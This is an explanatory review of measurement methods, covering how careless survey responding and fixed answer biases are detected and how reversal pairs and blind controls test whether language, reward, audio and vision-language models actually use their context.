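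Without reverse-keyed items, people who ignore the questions can make a scale look more reliable. Researchers often measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people's answers to different items rise and fall together. *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses* (Fong, Ho and Lam, 2010) shows that people who repeat one answer raise alpha when all the items point the same way and lower it when the scale mixes directions. Random answers can also raise alpha. If most people answer near the top of the scale, those who answer at random score lower on every item, which makes the items appear to measure something in common.

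### Item pairs and other indices

The revised version of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-false questionnaire used in clinical assessment, includes two scales built from pairs of items. The Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) uses pairs with similar meanings and adds a point whenever the answers disagree. The True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) uses pairs with opposite meanings, so giving the same answer twice is a contradiction. Two "true" answers count towards yes-saying and two "false" answers towards no-saying.

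An example shows why the test needs both. Suppose it has 50 similar pairs and 24 opposite pairs. Someone who always answers "true" never contradicts themselves on the similar pairs but does on all 24 opposite pairs. Someone who tosses a coin contradicts themselves on about 25 of the similar pairs. On the opposite pairs, they answer "true" twice about six times and "false" twice about six times. These contradictions cancel out, so TRIN shows no bias toward either answer.

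Researchers have tested such scales on answers known to be unrelated to the items. In *Detection of Random Responding on the MMPI-2*, Berry, Wetter and colleagues had groups of students answer the first 100 to 500 questions normally. They then deleted the context literally, by taking away the test booklets, and the students filled in the rest of the answer sheet at random. Later researchers simulated the careless answers instead. *Psychometric functioning of the MMPI-2-RF VRIN-r and TRIN-r scales* (2010), for example, examines how the scores change as the share of random or fixed answers grows.

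The MMPI's pair scales are too long for most surveys. Fong and colleagues give a minimum of 50 pairs for VRIN and 23 for TRIN. Shorter surveys can use the indices in the table, most of which Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025) describe in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*.

| Index | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Infrequency or bogus items | Count agreement with statements such as "I work 14 months in a year" | Looks odd; a few items sample only a few moments |
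| Instructed-response items | Ask for a particular answer, such as "slightly agree", and count failures | People who skim can still notice them |
| Long string | Count identical answers in a row | Misses random answers |
| Response variability | Take the standard deviation of a person's answers | Low values miss random answers |
| Synonyms and antonyms | Correlate a person's answers across related pairs | Needs many strongly related items |
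| Personal reliability | Correlate scores from two halves of each scale | Needs several scales |

A long string of identical answers is suspicious only if an attentive person would have varied their answers, so the items should measure different things or include reverse-keyed ones. A single different answer also breaks the string, but it only slightly changes response variability, the standard deviation of a person's answers. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who answers 1 to all 20 items has a standard deviation of 0. Changing one answer to 2 raises it to only 0.22, and alternating between 1 and 2 raises it to 0.51, while the maximum is 2.05.

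To calculate the synonym index, researchers first find pairs of items whose answers correlate strongly (a common threshold is 0.60), ideally among people known to have been careful. They then correlate one person's answers to the first item of each pair with the same person's answers to the second. If the person answered 5, 2, 4 and 1 to the first items and 4, 2, 5 and 1 to the second, the correlation is 0.9, which suggests careful reading. The antonym index uses the same method with pairs of opposite items and should be negative. Neither index can be calculated for someone who gave the same answer throughout, because correlation is undefined when a list has no variation.

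### How well the indices find careless people

To measure how accurately a method detects careless answers, researchers need to know who was careless. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) therefore told some participants to answer carelessly. In their first experiment, 357 conscripts watched a video of an actor playing an officer candidate and then rated the candidate's personality on 60 items, half of them reverse-keyed. The researchers told one group to answer carefully, another to answer the last 20 items carelessly, and another to answer every item carelessly. They told the two careless groups to finish as quickly as possible without getting caught.

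The table gives each index's AUROC for telling careless people from careful ones, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Index | Careless in the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Three bogus items | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Longest string | No better than guessing | 0.64 |
| Response time | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Antonyms | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Synonyms | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Personal reliability | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The consistency indices did well, and combining indices improved detection further. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of careful people, all the effective indirect indices together caught 69% of the partly careless group and 73% of the fully careless group. The bogus items caught 35% and 47%.

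The instructions may explain the poor result for long strings, since repeating one answer is an obvious way to get caught. Denison and Wiernik made a similar objection to an earlier experiment by Goldammer's group, whose instructions encouraged only inconsistent answers. They cite a dataset in which 3.5% of participants picked the same option repeatedly throughout the survey. An index can therefore fail in an experiment where few participants answer in the way it was designed to detect.

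These methods can also perform much worse. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* (Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs, 2021) compared simulated careless answers with answers from people told to rush. One index measures how far a person's pattern of answers is from the average. It flagged every simulated random respondent but only 18% of the people told to rush. The antonym index flagged 11% of them, perhaps because the questionnaire had few strongly opposed items, so the researchers had to accept pairs with a correlation of only −0.20.

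Their best method was a machine learning model that used both answers and response times. It flagged 60% of careless people and 29% of careful ones. Since only 10% of the test sample was careless, 81% of the people it flagged had answered carefully. The best combination in Goldammer and colleagues' experiment would have the same problem to a lesser extent. If 100 of 1,000 people were careless throughout, it would flag 73 of them and 45 careful people.

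The usefulness of an index therefore depends on how common carelessness is, and estimates vary widely. Bowling and colleagues estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses are careless, while estimates in the studies that Schroeders and colleagues collected range from 3.5% to 46%, partly because the studies define carelessness differently. Rates also depend on the setting. *Inconsistent Responding in a Criminal Forensic Setting* (Gu, Reddy and colleagues, 2017) reports that 31% of MMPI profiles from criminal forensic evaluations were invalid because of random or fixed answers.

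### Separating trait from bias in 56 models

Researchers often give language models personality questionnaires and report the scores as a psychological profile. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) compared 56 models with 20,993 people to find out what such scores measure. All answered the same 300 items about five personality traits on a scale from 1 to 5. For each trait, 40% to 60% of the items were reverse-keyed. The models saw every item in a fresh chat, so they could not copy their earlier answers.

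Let $R_{ij}$ be the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$. The response equation is

$$R_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait, and $k_j$ is $+1$ for a forward-keyed item and $-1$ for a reverse-keyed one. The bias $b_i$ moves all of the respondent's answers up or down regardless of what the items say, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Averaged over many items, the noise nearly disappears, and the mean answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are

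$$\bar R_{f,i} \approx \theta_i + b_i, \qquad \bar R_{r,i} \approx 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

Subtracting one mean from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Half the difference therefore gives an estimate of the trait, and half the sum gives an estimate of the bias:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_{f,i} - \bar R_{r,i}), \qquad \hat b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_{f,i} + \bar R_{r,i}) - m$$

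Suppose a model's answers average 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. The estimated trait is $3 + 0.4 = 3.4$, slightly above the midpoint, and the bias is $3.8 - 3 = 0.8$. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would score the model 4.2 and call it outgoing, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would flip 3.4 to 2.6 and call it reserved. A person with averages of 4.2 and 2.0 has a trait estimate of 4.1 and a bias of only 0.1, so both halves of the questionnaire give similar scores.

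A trait estimate near the midpoint is ambiguous. A model that answers 4 to everything gets a trait estimate of exactly 3 and a bias of 1. Random answers from the whole scale give a trait estimate of about 3 and no bias, as do the answers of an attentive respondent with a moderate level of the trait. The estimators therefore detect a fixed tendency but not randomness, much like TRIN without VRIN.

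### Why a positive correlation indicates bias

The correlation between the two means shows what respondents differ in. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, some have high means on both kinds of item and others have low means on both, so the correlation is positive. When trait and bias vary independently, the covariance is

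$$\text{Cov}(\bar R_f, \bar R_r) = \text{Var}(b) - \text{Var}(\theta)$$

Each mean has a variance of about $\text{Var}(\theta) + \text{Var}(b)$, again because averaging removes most of the noise. Dividing the covariance by this sum gives the correlation $\rho$, and rearranging gives the share of variation that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(b)}{\text{Var}(\theta) + \text{Var}(b)} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

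For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so the bias share is 9% for people and 84% for models. The other traits gave similar results.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | Without 5 constant models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
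| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models answered every item with the same number, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation. Trouble with negation does not explain the result either, because the correlations stayed almost the same when Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-keyed items that contain no negation.

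These percentages describe differences between respondents, not the share of items a model ignores. If every model had the same level of a trait, even tiny differences in bias would account for all of the variation. The models' trait estimates did cluster near the midpoint, as one would expect if the models ignored the items. A language model could also reasonably give neutral answers to items such as "I like to go to parties", although neutral answers alone would not produce a bias.

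The bias also explains why models can seem to have consistent profiles. Meyer and colleagues extended the comparison to 29 instruments, including risk questionnaires and choices between lotteries. In a lottery task, the equivalent of balanced keying is to label the risky option A in some problems and B in others. The larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers seemed, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 among people. Where all or nearly all items pointed the same way, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a stable trait. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to about zero.

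More capable models have less bias, but the effect of size is weak. Among 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the logarithm of size and the absolute bias was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. The ten proprietary models, tested in April and May 2026, had less bias. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion.

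### A preference for a word or a reluctance to accept

A model that gives the same answer when a question is reversed may be biased toward one word, such as "No". It may also say "No" because it requires strong evidence to accept a statement. These two causes are easy to confuse if every question is worded in the same direction.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concludes that the models favour "No" whether it means agreement or disagreement, unlike people, who tend to say yes. Five models answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version of each question offered two options, and other versions asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with the first option. In English, switching from the neutral version to a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers that rejected the first option by 31% to 203%. The German and Polish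 results showed no clear pattern.

However, Braun's published counts do not support this conclusion well. Answering "No" to "Do you disagree?" means accepting the first option, but the analysis compares the number of these answers with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral version. The table instead shows how often each model rejected the first option in the 3,394 English questions. The last column is the share of "Yes" answers across the agree and disagree versions combined.

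| Model | Neutral | "Agree" | "Disagree" | Share of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,115 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 1,978 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 837 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,105 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 1,977 | 1,918 | 49% |

All five models rejected the first option more often in both reworded versions, which looks like a bias against accepting a suggested answer. A model with no bias toward either word would say "Yes" to one version and "No" to the other, so 50% of its answers would be "Yes". GPT-4o came close to this, but the other four said "Yes" more often, either because they are biased toward that word or because they had trouble with "disagree".

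Other evidence suggests that the preferred word varies between models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on whether conclusions follow from statements such as "Bob is probably at the party". Most had a fixed preference, some for "Yes" and some for "No". Average accuracy can hide this, since a model that always answers "Yes" is right half the time on a balanced test. The paper therefore reports whichever is lower, a model's accuracy on questions where "Yes" is correct or its accuracy on those where "No" is correct. A model that always answers "Yes" then scores 0%, and only 9 of the 29 models beat chance.

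In one study, rewording a negation without changing its meaning changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. If a model's answers to a question and its reversed version contradict each other, the model may therefore have misread one of them, which is a reason to use several reversed wordings.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's preference for a word from its demand for evidence. Each question describes a situation and a tool and asks whether using the tool is wise. A rule gives the question an evidence score from −3 to +3 according to how much closer the tool brings the situation to its goal. A humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one, and "Yes" is correct when the score is above zero. The researchers fit a curve to each model's answers to find the score at which it would say "Yes" half the time. If this score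 is above zero, the model says "Yes" less often than the rule warrants.

They then reverse the question, asking for instance whether using the tool is a mistake, so that "No" now favours using it. Let $t$ be the model's threshold for using the tool and $w$ its preference for the word "No", measured on the same scale. The two crossing points are

$$\tau_{\text{original}} = t + w, \qquad \tau_{\text{reversed}} = t - w$$

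If a model's crossing points are 4 and −3, then $t = 0.5$ and $w = 3.5$. Its answers seem to show a strong preference against using tools in the original wording and a strong preference for using them in the reversed one, but the model is mostly biased toward answering "No". Half the difference between the crossing points gives the bias here, unlike in Meyer and colleagues' estimators, because the answers have already been recoded as for or against using the tool.

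Of the 16 models tested this way, four had a preference for "No" of 3 to 4 points and a threshold within one point of zero. The other 12 stayed reluctant even after the preference for "No" was removed. Neither number measures whether a model takes the situation into account, so Dong and colleagues also compare the same tool in two situations that require opposite answers. A model that ignores the situation favours "Yes" equally in both, while one that is too permissive may answer "Yes" to both but favours it more strongly where the tool would help.

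### Whether preference training causes the bias

Most of these studies compare finished models, which differ in architecture, pretraining data and every later stage of training. Meyer and colleagues did not test any models from before post-training, and they doubt that post-training explains the bias. They argue that training models to please users by agreeing should bias them towards agreement, but the direction of the bias varies between models. A tendency to give socially desirable answers would depend on the content of the items, so it would show up in the trait estimates.

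The argument rules out a general push towards agreement. It is weaker against preference training itself, because developers use different data, and one dataset may reward agreement while another rewards caution. Dong and colleagues found that two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. Size can't explain this difference, but the releases may differ in more than their preference training.

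According to Hasan and colleagues, Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models in 2024, some with RLHF and some without, on 2,578 pairs of survey questions and found that the models generally did not share human response biases. RLHF made models less sensitive to changes in a question that bias people's answers, but more sensitive to other changes. The results are mainly of historical interest because the models were from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3. Only 176 of the questions concerned acquiescence, and Braun objects that they used phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which can make a "Yes" ambiguous.

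A more direct test would give the same model a balanced questionnaire before and after preference training and compare the two estimates of its bias. The model may not follow the answer format reliably before preference training, but researchers can instead measure the probability it assigns to each option, as Meyer and colleagues did in some of their checks.

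## Contexts that should reverse the preference

A reversal pair is two contexts for the same two responses, chosen so that the better response differs between them. Both responses are relevant in each context, whereas they would not be under a random prompt. In the terminal example, one context has a beginner who needs the tutorial, and the other has an administrator who needs only `ls -a`.

A rule based only on the responses must pick the same one in both contexts, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. It scores exactly 50%, no matter how it weighs length, tone or quality. Balanced keying in questionnaires uses the same logic to detect people who agree with everything.

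### Splitting the two gaps

Suppose response 1 is better in the first context and response 2 is better in the second. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the reward gaps in the two contexts, in both cases the score of response 1 minus the score of response 2. If the contexts count equally, the context-free component $F$ is half the sum of the gaps, and the context-dependent component $H$ is half the difference:

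$$F = \frac{D_1 + D_2}{2}, \qquad H = \frac{D_1 - D_2}{2}$$

The gaps are then $D_1 = F + H$ and $D_2 = F - H$. The model is right in both contexts if $D_1$ is positive and $D_2$ is negative, which happens exactly when $H > |F|$.

For example, if $D_1 = 2.0$ and $D_2 = 1.2$, then $F = 1.6$ and $H = 0.4$. Changing the context lowers the model's probability that response 1 wins from 88% to 77%. But the model prefers response 1 in both contexts, because its fixed preference for that response is four times as large as the effect of the context. A negative $H$ would mean that the context moves the preference in the wrong direction.

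When two contexts have equal weight, the method of Mao and colleagues gives the same split, because the probabilities from the remaining gaps average one half only if the gaps are equal and opposite.

A small effect can be enough to reverse a preference. If the gaps are 0.2 and −0.2, the model is right both times with an $H$ of only 0.2, because it has no fixed preference to overcome. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) therefore measures both how far a changed scenario shifts the probability of an action and how often the preferred action flips. It also counts the scenarios where the original preference was nearly even and a small shift is enough to flip it.

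### Why both verdicts have to be right

Paired accuracy is the share of reversal pairs in which a model is right in both contexts. It is a special case of a measure from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), under which a model gets credit for a group of closely related test items only if it gets all of them right. The table compares paired accuracy with average accuracy, which counts each verdict separately.

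| Behaviour | Average accuracy | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the same response in both contexts | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each verdict | 50% | 25% |
| Always reverses, but in the right direction only half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Reverses correctly on half the pairs and never on the rest | 75% | 50% |
| Gets each verdict right 75% of the time, independently | 75% | 56% |

The first three behaviours have the same average accuracy, although only the first is a fixed preference. A fixed preference has a lower paired accuracy than a coin toss, which averages 25%, so a result well below 25% suggests that the context rarely changes the choice.

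*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) examines what values this stricter measure can take at a given average accuracy $A$. For pairs, the paired accuracy is at most $A$, which happens when the model gets both verdicts right or both wrong in every pair. It is at least $2A - 1$, or zero if that is negative, which happens when the model gets at least one verdict right in as many pairs as possible.

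### Reasonable Preference Reversal

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues released the Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets, which consist entirely of reversal pairs. They started with 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria that a reasonable person might apply and two good responses, one better under each criterion. The criteria had to come from unrelated categories, which ruled out pairs such as brevity and detail.

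GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed the results, with instructions to reject doubtful cases. It also turned each criterion into a scenario that implies the criterion without stating it. After another round of filtering, 10,167 pairs remained for training and 1,000 for testing.

One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response discusses nutrition and history, which matches a criterion asking for nutritional and historical facts and a scenario in which the user is a student writing for a nutrition class. The second discusses the pizza business, which matches a criterion asking for the economic impact on the food industry and a scenario in which the student is preparing for a business competition.

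Pitis and colleagues checked 100 examples of each kind without seeing the labels. They agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The table shows the models' average accuracy in percent.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 52 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral reward model 7B | 51 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| The same Mistral model, fine-tuned on the training pairs | 51 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
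| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

Without the context, every model is close to guessing, so nearly all of the accuracy above 50% comes from the context. This is unusual. On Preference Bench, another dataset with explicit criteria, UltraRM scored 88.8% without the criterion and 91.0% with it.

Pitis and colleagues did not report paired accuracy. UltraRM averaged 77.3% on scenarios, so its paired accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to 77%. It may have preferred the same response regardless of context in a large share of the pairs.

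The requirement that both responses be good probably also keeps $F$ small, which makes reversals easier. A harder experiment used ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which people had preferred one response. Pitis and colleagues added a criterion in which they asked for examples of bad responses and said that poor responses should get higher ratings. The ratings of a model that followed this criterion would not match most of the human choices. UltraRM's ratings still matched 71.9% of them, compared with 77.1% without the criterion.

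The fine-tuned Mistral model agreed with 51.8%, down from 77.2%. On average, the criterion cancelled the model's usual preference but did not reverse it. A model can therefore score 98.5% on pairs of good responses and still fail to reverse a strong preference for quality when the context requires it.

### Reversing a user's past choices

A user's earlier choices can also be the context. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that see four of a user's past comparisons before judging a new pair of responses. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of the past comparisons without changing the responses. They kept a swap only if every simulated user who fitted the altered history would pick the other response in the new pair, to make sure that the swap should reverse the preference.

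The models changed only 14% of the predictions that had originally been right. The history raised their accuracy on one training set from about 50% to at least 97%, so they had learned to use it in some way. But they scored only 52% to 53% on new prompts from the same dataset, which suggests that they had memorised training examples and never learned to infer what a user likes. The models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

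Wang and colleagues propose using the history to adjust some of the reward model's weights. For a simplified version of the model, they prove that reversing every label in the history exactly reverses the effect of the adjustment on the reward gap. If the gap is $M_0$ before the adjustment and the original history changes it by $\delta$, the two gaps are

$$M_0 + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad M_0 - \delta$$

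Here $M_0$ is the half-sum $F$, and $\delta$ is the half-difference $H$. Even with this perfect symmetry, the prediction flips only if $|\delta| > |M_0|$.

In the experiments, the adjusted models changed 78% of the predictions that had been right. They also scored 74% to 75% on new prompts from the dataset where the original models had scored close to chance. A large fixed preference may explain some of the 22% of predictions that didn't change. The proof doesn't cover all of these cases because the experiments didn't always reverse every label.

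### A preference that should sometimes be set aside

An assistant that remembers a user's preference still needs to recognise when the preference doesn't apply. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations of a pair, but only one situation calls for following the preference.

In one pair, the user likes extremely spicy food and asks what to order at a noodle place. In the first situation, nobody else is sharing the bowl, so a very spicy hot pot is a good choice. In the second, someone is sharing it and has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce, so something milder is better.

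In the selection task, models choose from four replies. One follows the preference, two set it aside and one answers a different question. In the writing task, models write their own answers. A model succeeds on a pair if it follows the preference in the first situation and sets it aside in the second. In the writing task, an AI judge must also find that both answers suit their situations. All figures in the table are percentages.

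| Model | Selects preference when it fits | Selects preference when it doesn't | Both selections right | Both written answers right | Both written answers use the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0 | 18.3 | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1 | 18.4 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 14.7 | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 22.9 | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
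| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4 | 23.0 | 55.2 | 13.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6 | 20.3 | 54.1 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

Averaging a model's accuracy across the two situations can hide how rarely it gets both right. Grok 4.6 follows the preference 75.1% of the time when it should and avoids it 42.6% of the time when it should, which averages to 59%, but it gets both situations right in only 24% of pairs.

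Lu and colleagues ran two controls on the selection task. When they removed the situation, five models selected the preference in 83% to 90% of cases on both sides of the pairs, so the models could no longer tell the sides apart. When they removed the remembered preference instead, half to two thirds of the difference between the sides remained. Models can therefore often make the right choice from the situation and the wording of the replies, without information about the user's tastes.

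In the writing task, models usually applied the preference in both situations. Even on pairs where a model had made both selections correctly, it used the preference in both written answers 72% to 92% of the time. A stricter instruction, which explained that a true preference might not apply, raised GPT-6 Astra's success from 17.9% to 26.8%.

The grading may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which an answer offered alternatives without committing to one, although such an answer can be helpful. Some of the failures are also debatable. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 suggested skipping the urn, buying food and walking to another shop for coffee. The AI judge marked this unsuitable, but the user had a free afternoon and might have liked the idea. No human graded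 the written answers to check the judge.

### Setting a label against the audio

A cue-conflict test makes two parts of the context contradict each other and counts how often the verdict follows each. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to six models that judge recorded speech. In the recordings, actors speak two neutral sentences in eight different emotions, so the words don't reveal the emotion. Along with each recording, the judges received a text description that included a wrong emotion label attributed to a classifier.

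| Judge | Correct, audio only | Correct, audio and wrong label | Followed the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 68% | 38% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 10% | 86% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 0% | 100% |
| Voxtral Small | 17% | 0% | 86% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 5% | 91% |

A judge that picked wrong emotions at random would match the supplied label 14% of the time, and every judge in the table matched it far more often. These judges clearly use their context, but they rely on the label much more than on the recording.

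Following the label can be reasonable. The real classifier was right 80% of the time, better than any of the judges on their own, and a judge couldn't know that the label in the test was always wrong. But a verdict copied from a label provides no independent check of the audio. When the description contained the classifier's actual labels and the judges had no recording, five of the six scored 80%, exactly the classifier's accuracy.

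The position of a label also matters. Park and colleagues gave GPT-Audio the wrong emotion as a reference answer. The model followed this answer 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% of the time when it was a hint in the grading instructions.

Wrong labels for the spoken language had much less effect. Four judges still identified the language in 97% to 100% of recordings, and Park and colleagues conclude that judges reject a wrong label when they can hear the right answer. But the text description also contained a transcript, which reveals the language, so the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it seems. Without the recording, five of the six judges were still right 80% to 100% of the time despite the wrong label.

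The experiment with reference answers is more convincing because it paired the recording with a label but no such description. Gemini never repeated a wrong language label there, but it repeated a wrong emotion label in 58% to 85% of cases, depending on the label's position.

Swapping the order of two recordings also reverses the correct answer, from "A" to "B". When Park and colleagues joined the two recordings into one audio stream, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position in both orders every time, so its average accuracy was 50% and its paired accuracy was zero.

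### Easy contexts and disputed labels

Reversal pairs are useful only if the context changes which response is better, and researchers often ensure this by making the contexts very clear. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering makes the right response rather easy to identify given the context. Real users, though, often leave out the relevant facts or mention them among many irrelevant ones.

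Subtler contexts lead to more disputes. Two annotators independently reviewed 200 pairs from PairPref, and both confirmed the intended direction in 180. In another 16, both thought the preference applied in the opposite situation. All 16 were among the 107 pairs in which Lu and colleagues had rewritten situations before the review. The models had answered the original versions, which nobody reviewed in this way, so the 8% isn't an error rate for the benchmark. Only 78.5% of pairs had a preference-following reply that both annotators accepted in the situation it was supposed to fit, so even a perfect model might score well below 100% on the selection task.

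A context that states the criterion outright mainly tests whether a model follows instructions. Given a request for nutritional facts, the model only has to find the response that contains them. If the context instead mentions a nutrition class, the model also has to infer what the student needs, which probably explains why UltraRM scored about ten points lower on scenarios than on stated criteria.

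Models can also fail when the criterion is explicit. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 AI judges altered definitions of an unsafe request. One definition treated any mention of sexual content as unsafe and any mention of self-harm as safe. On a multilingual set of requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new definitions required them to change more than 15%.

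When Alloula and colleagues kept the same rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, so misunderstanding the rules can't be the whole explanation. The judges seem to apply a fixed meaning of "unsafe" that a definition in the prompt only partly overrides.

A test made up entirely of reversals can also reward a model for overreacting. In *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), researchers changed one circumstance of a task and asked whether a software tool was still suitable, without requiring the answer to change. The answer changed in only 62 (15%) of the 408 pairs that passed review. A model that changed its answer whenever a detail changed could do very well on those 62 pairs and fail the other 346. A good test therefore also needs pairs in which the context changes but the better response stays the same, as when the administrator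 moves to another city and should still get `ls -a`.

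## Answering questions about a missing image

A vision-language model takes an image and text and writes an answer. The image is part of the context, so a model that uses it should answer the same question differently for different pictures. But many questions have an answer that someone could guess without seeing the picture. Bananas are usually yellow, and the answer to a "How many" question is often "two". A model's language prior is what it would answer from the text alone. A strong prior can make a model seem to understand images, much as a preference for long responses can make a reward model seem to understand prompts.

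The answer options can also reveal the answer. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, therefore has two controls. One removes the image, and the other removes the question but keeps the image and the options.

### Balanced images and changed answers

Researchers first studied language priors closely in VQA, a dataset of questions that people asked about photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, point out that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. People wrote the questions while looking at the image, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless the image showed one.

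To weaken these priors, Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question and 24 images similar to the original. The workers picked an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. This image and the original form a reversal pair. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image. Few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow, for example.

The table shows percent accuracy for two models with similar architectures, one of which received only the question. The last column shows their accuracy after training on a balanced set about the same size as the original.

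| Model | Original training and test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| Question and image | 54.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 |
| Difference | 6.2 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

On the balanced test, both models lost 6.8 points. This fits Goyal and colleagues' conclusion that models with access to the image relied heavily on the prior. Balanced training increased the benefit of the image only slightly.

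Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, went further and made the prior misleading. They rearranged the dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. In one version, "tennis" was the most common sport in training and "skiing" in the test. A question-only model scored 16% on the rearranged balanced dataset, compared with 43% on the usual split. A strong model that used images fell from 60% to 36%, but it still beat the question-only model by 20 points, so it was using the images to some extent. The test measures how often a learned prior overrides what the image shows.

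### Blind accuracy and the gain from the image

Blind accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly without the image. The gain from the image is the model's accuracy with the image minus its blind accuracy on the same questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports a large gain for open models, which answered the paper's basic questions correctly 40% to 69% of the time with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

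Some researchers report a model's accuracy without the image as a percentage of its accuracy with the image, but this ratio can mislead. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with the image and 50% without it has a ratio of 71%, although its answers without the image are no better than random guesses.

Both measures also depend on how the researchers withhold the image.

| What the model gets | What it tests | What can confound the result |
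|---|---|---|
| Text only | Whether the question and options are enough | Refusals, empty answers or a default answer |
| Text and a notice that the image is missing | How well the model guesses when it knows it is guessing | The notice may change how the model answers |
| A grey or black image | The same as text only, with the usual input format | The model may react to the presence of any image |
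| A wrong image of the same kind | Whether this particular image matters | The image may mislead the model or partly fit the question |
| An unrelated image | Whether the model notices a mismatch | The mismatch may be too obvious |

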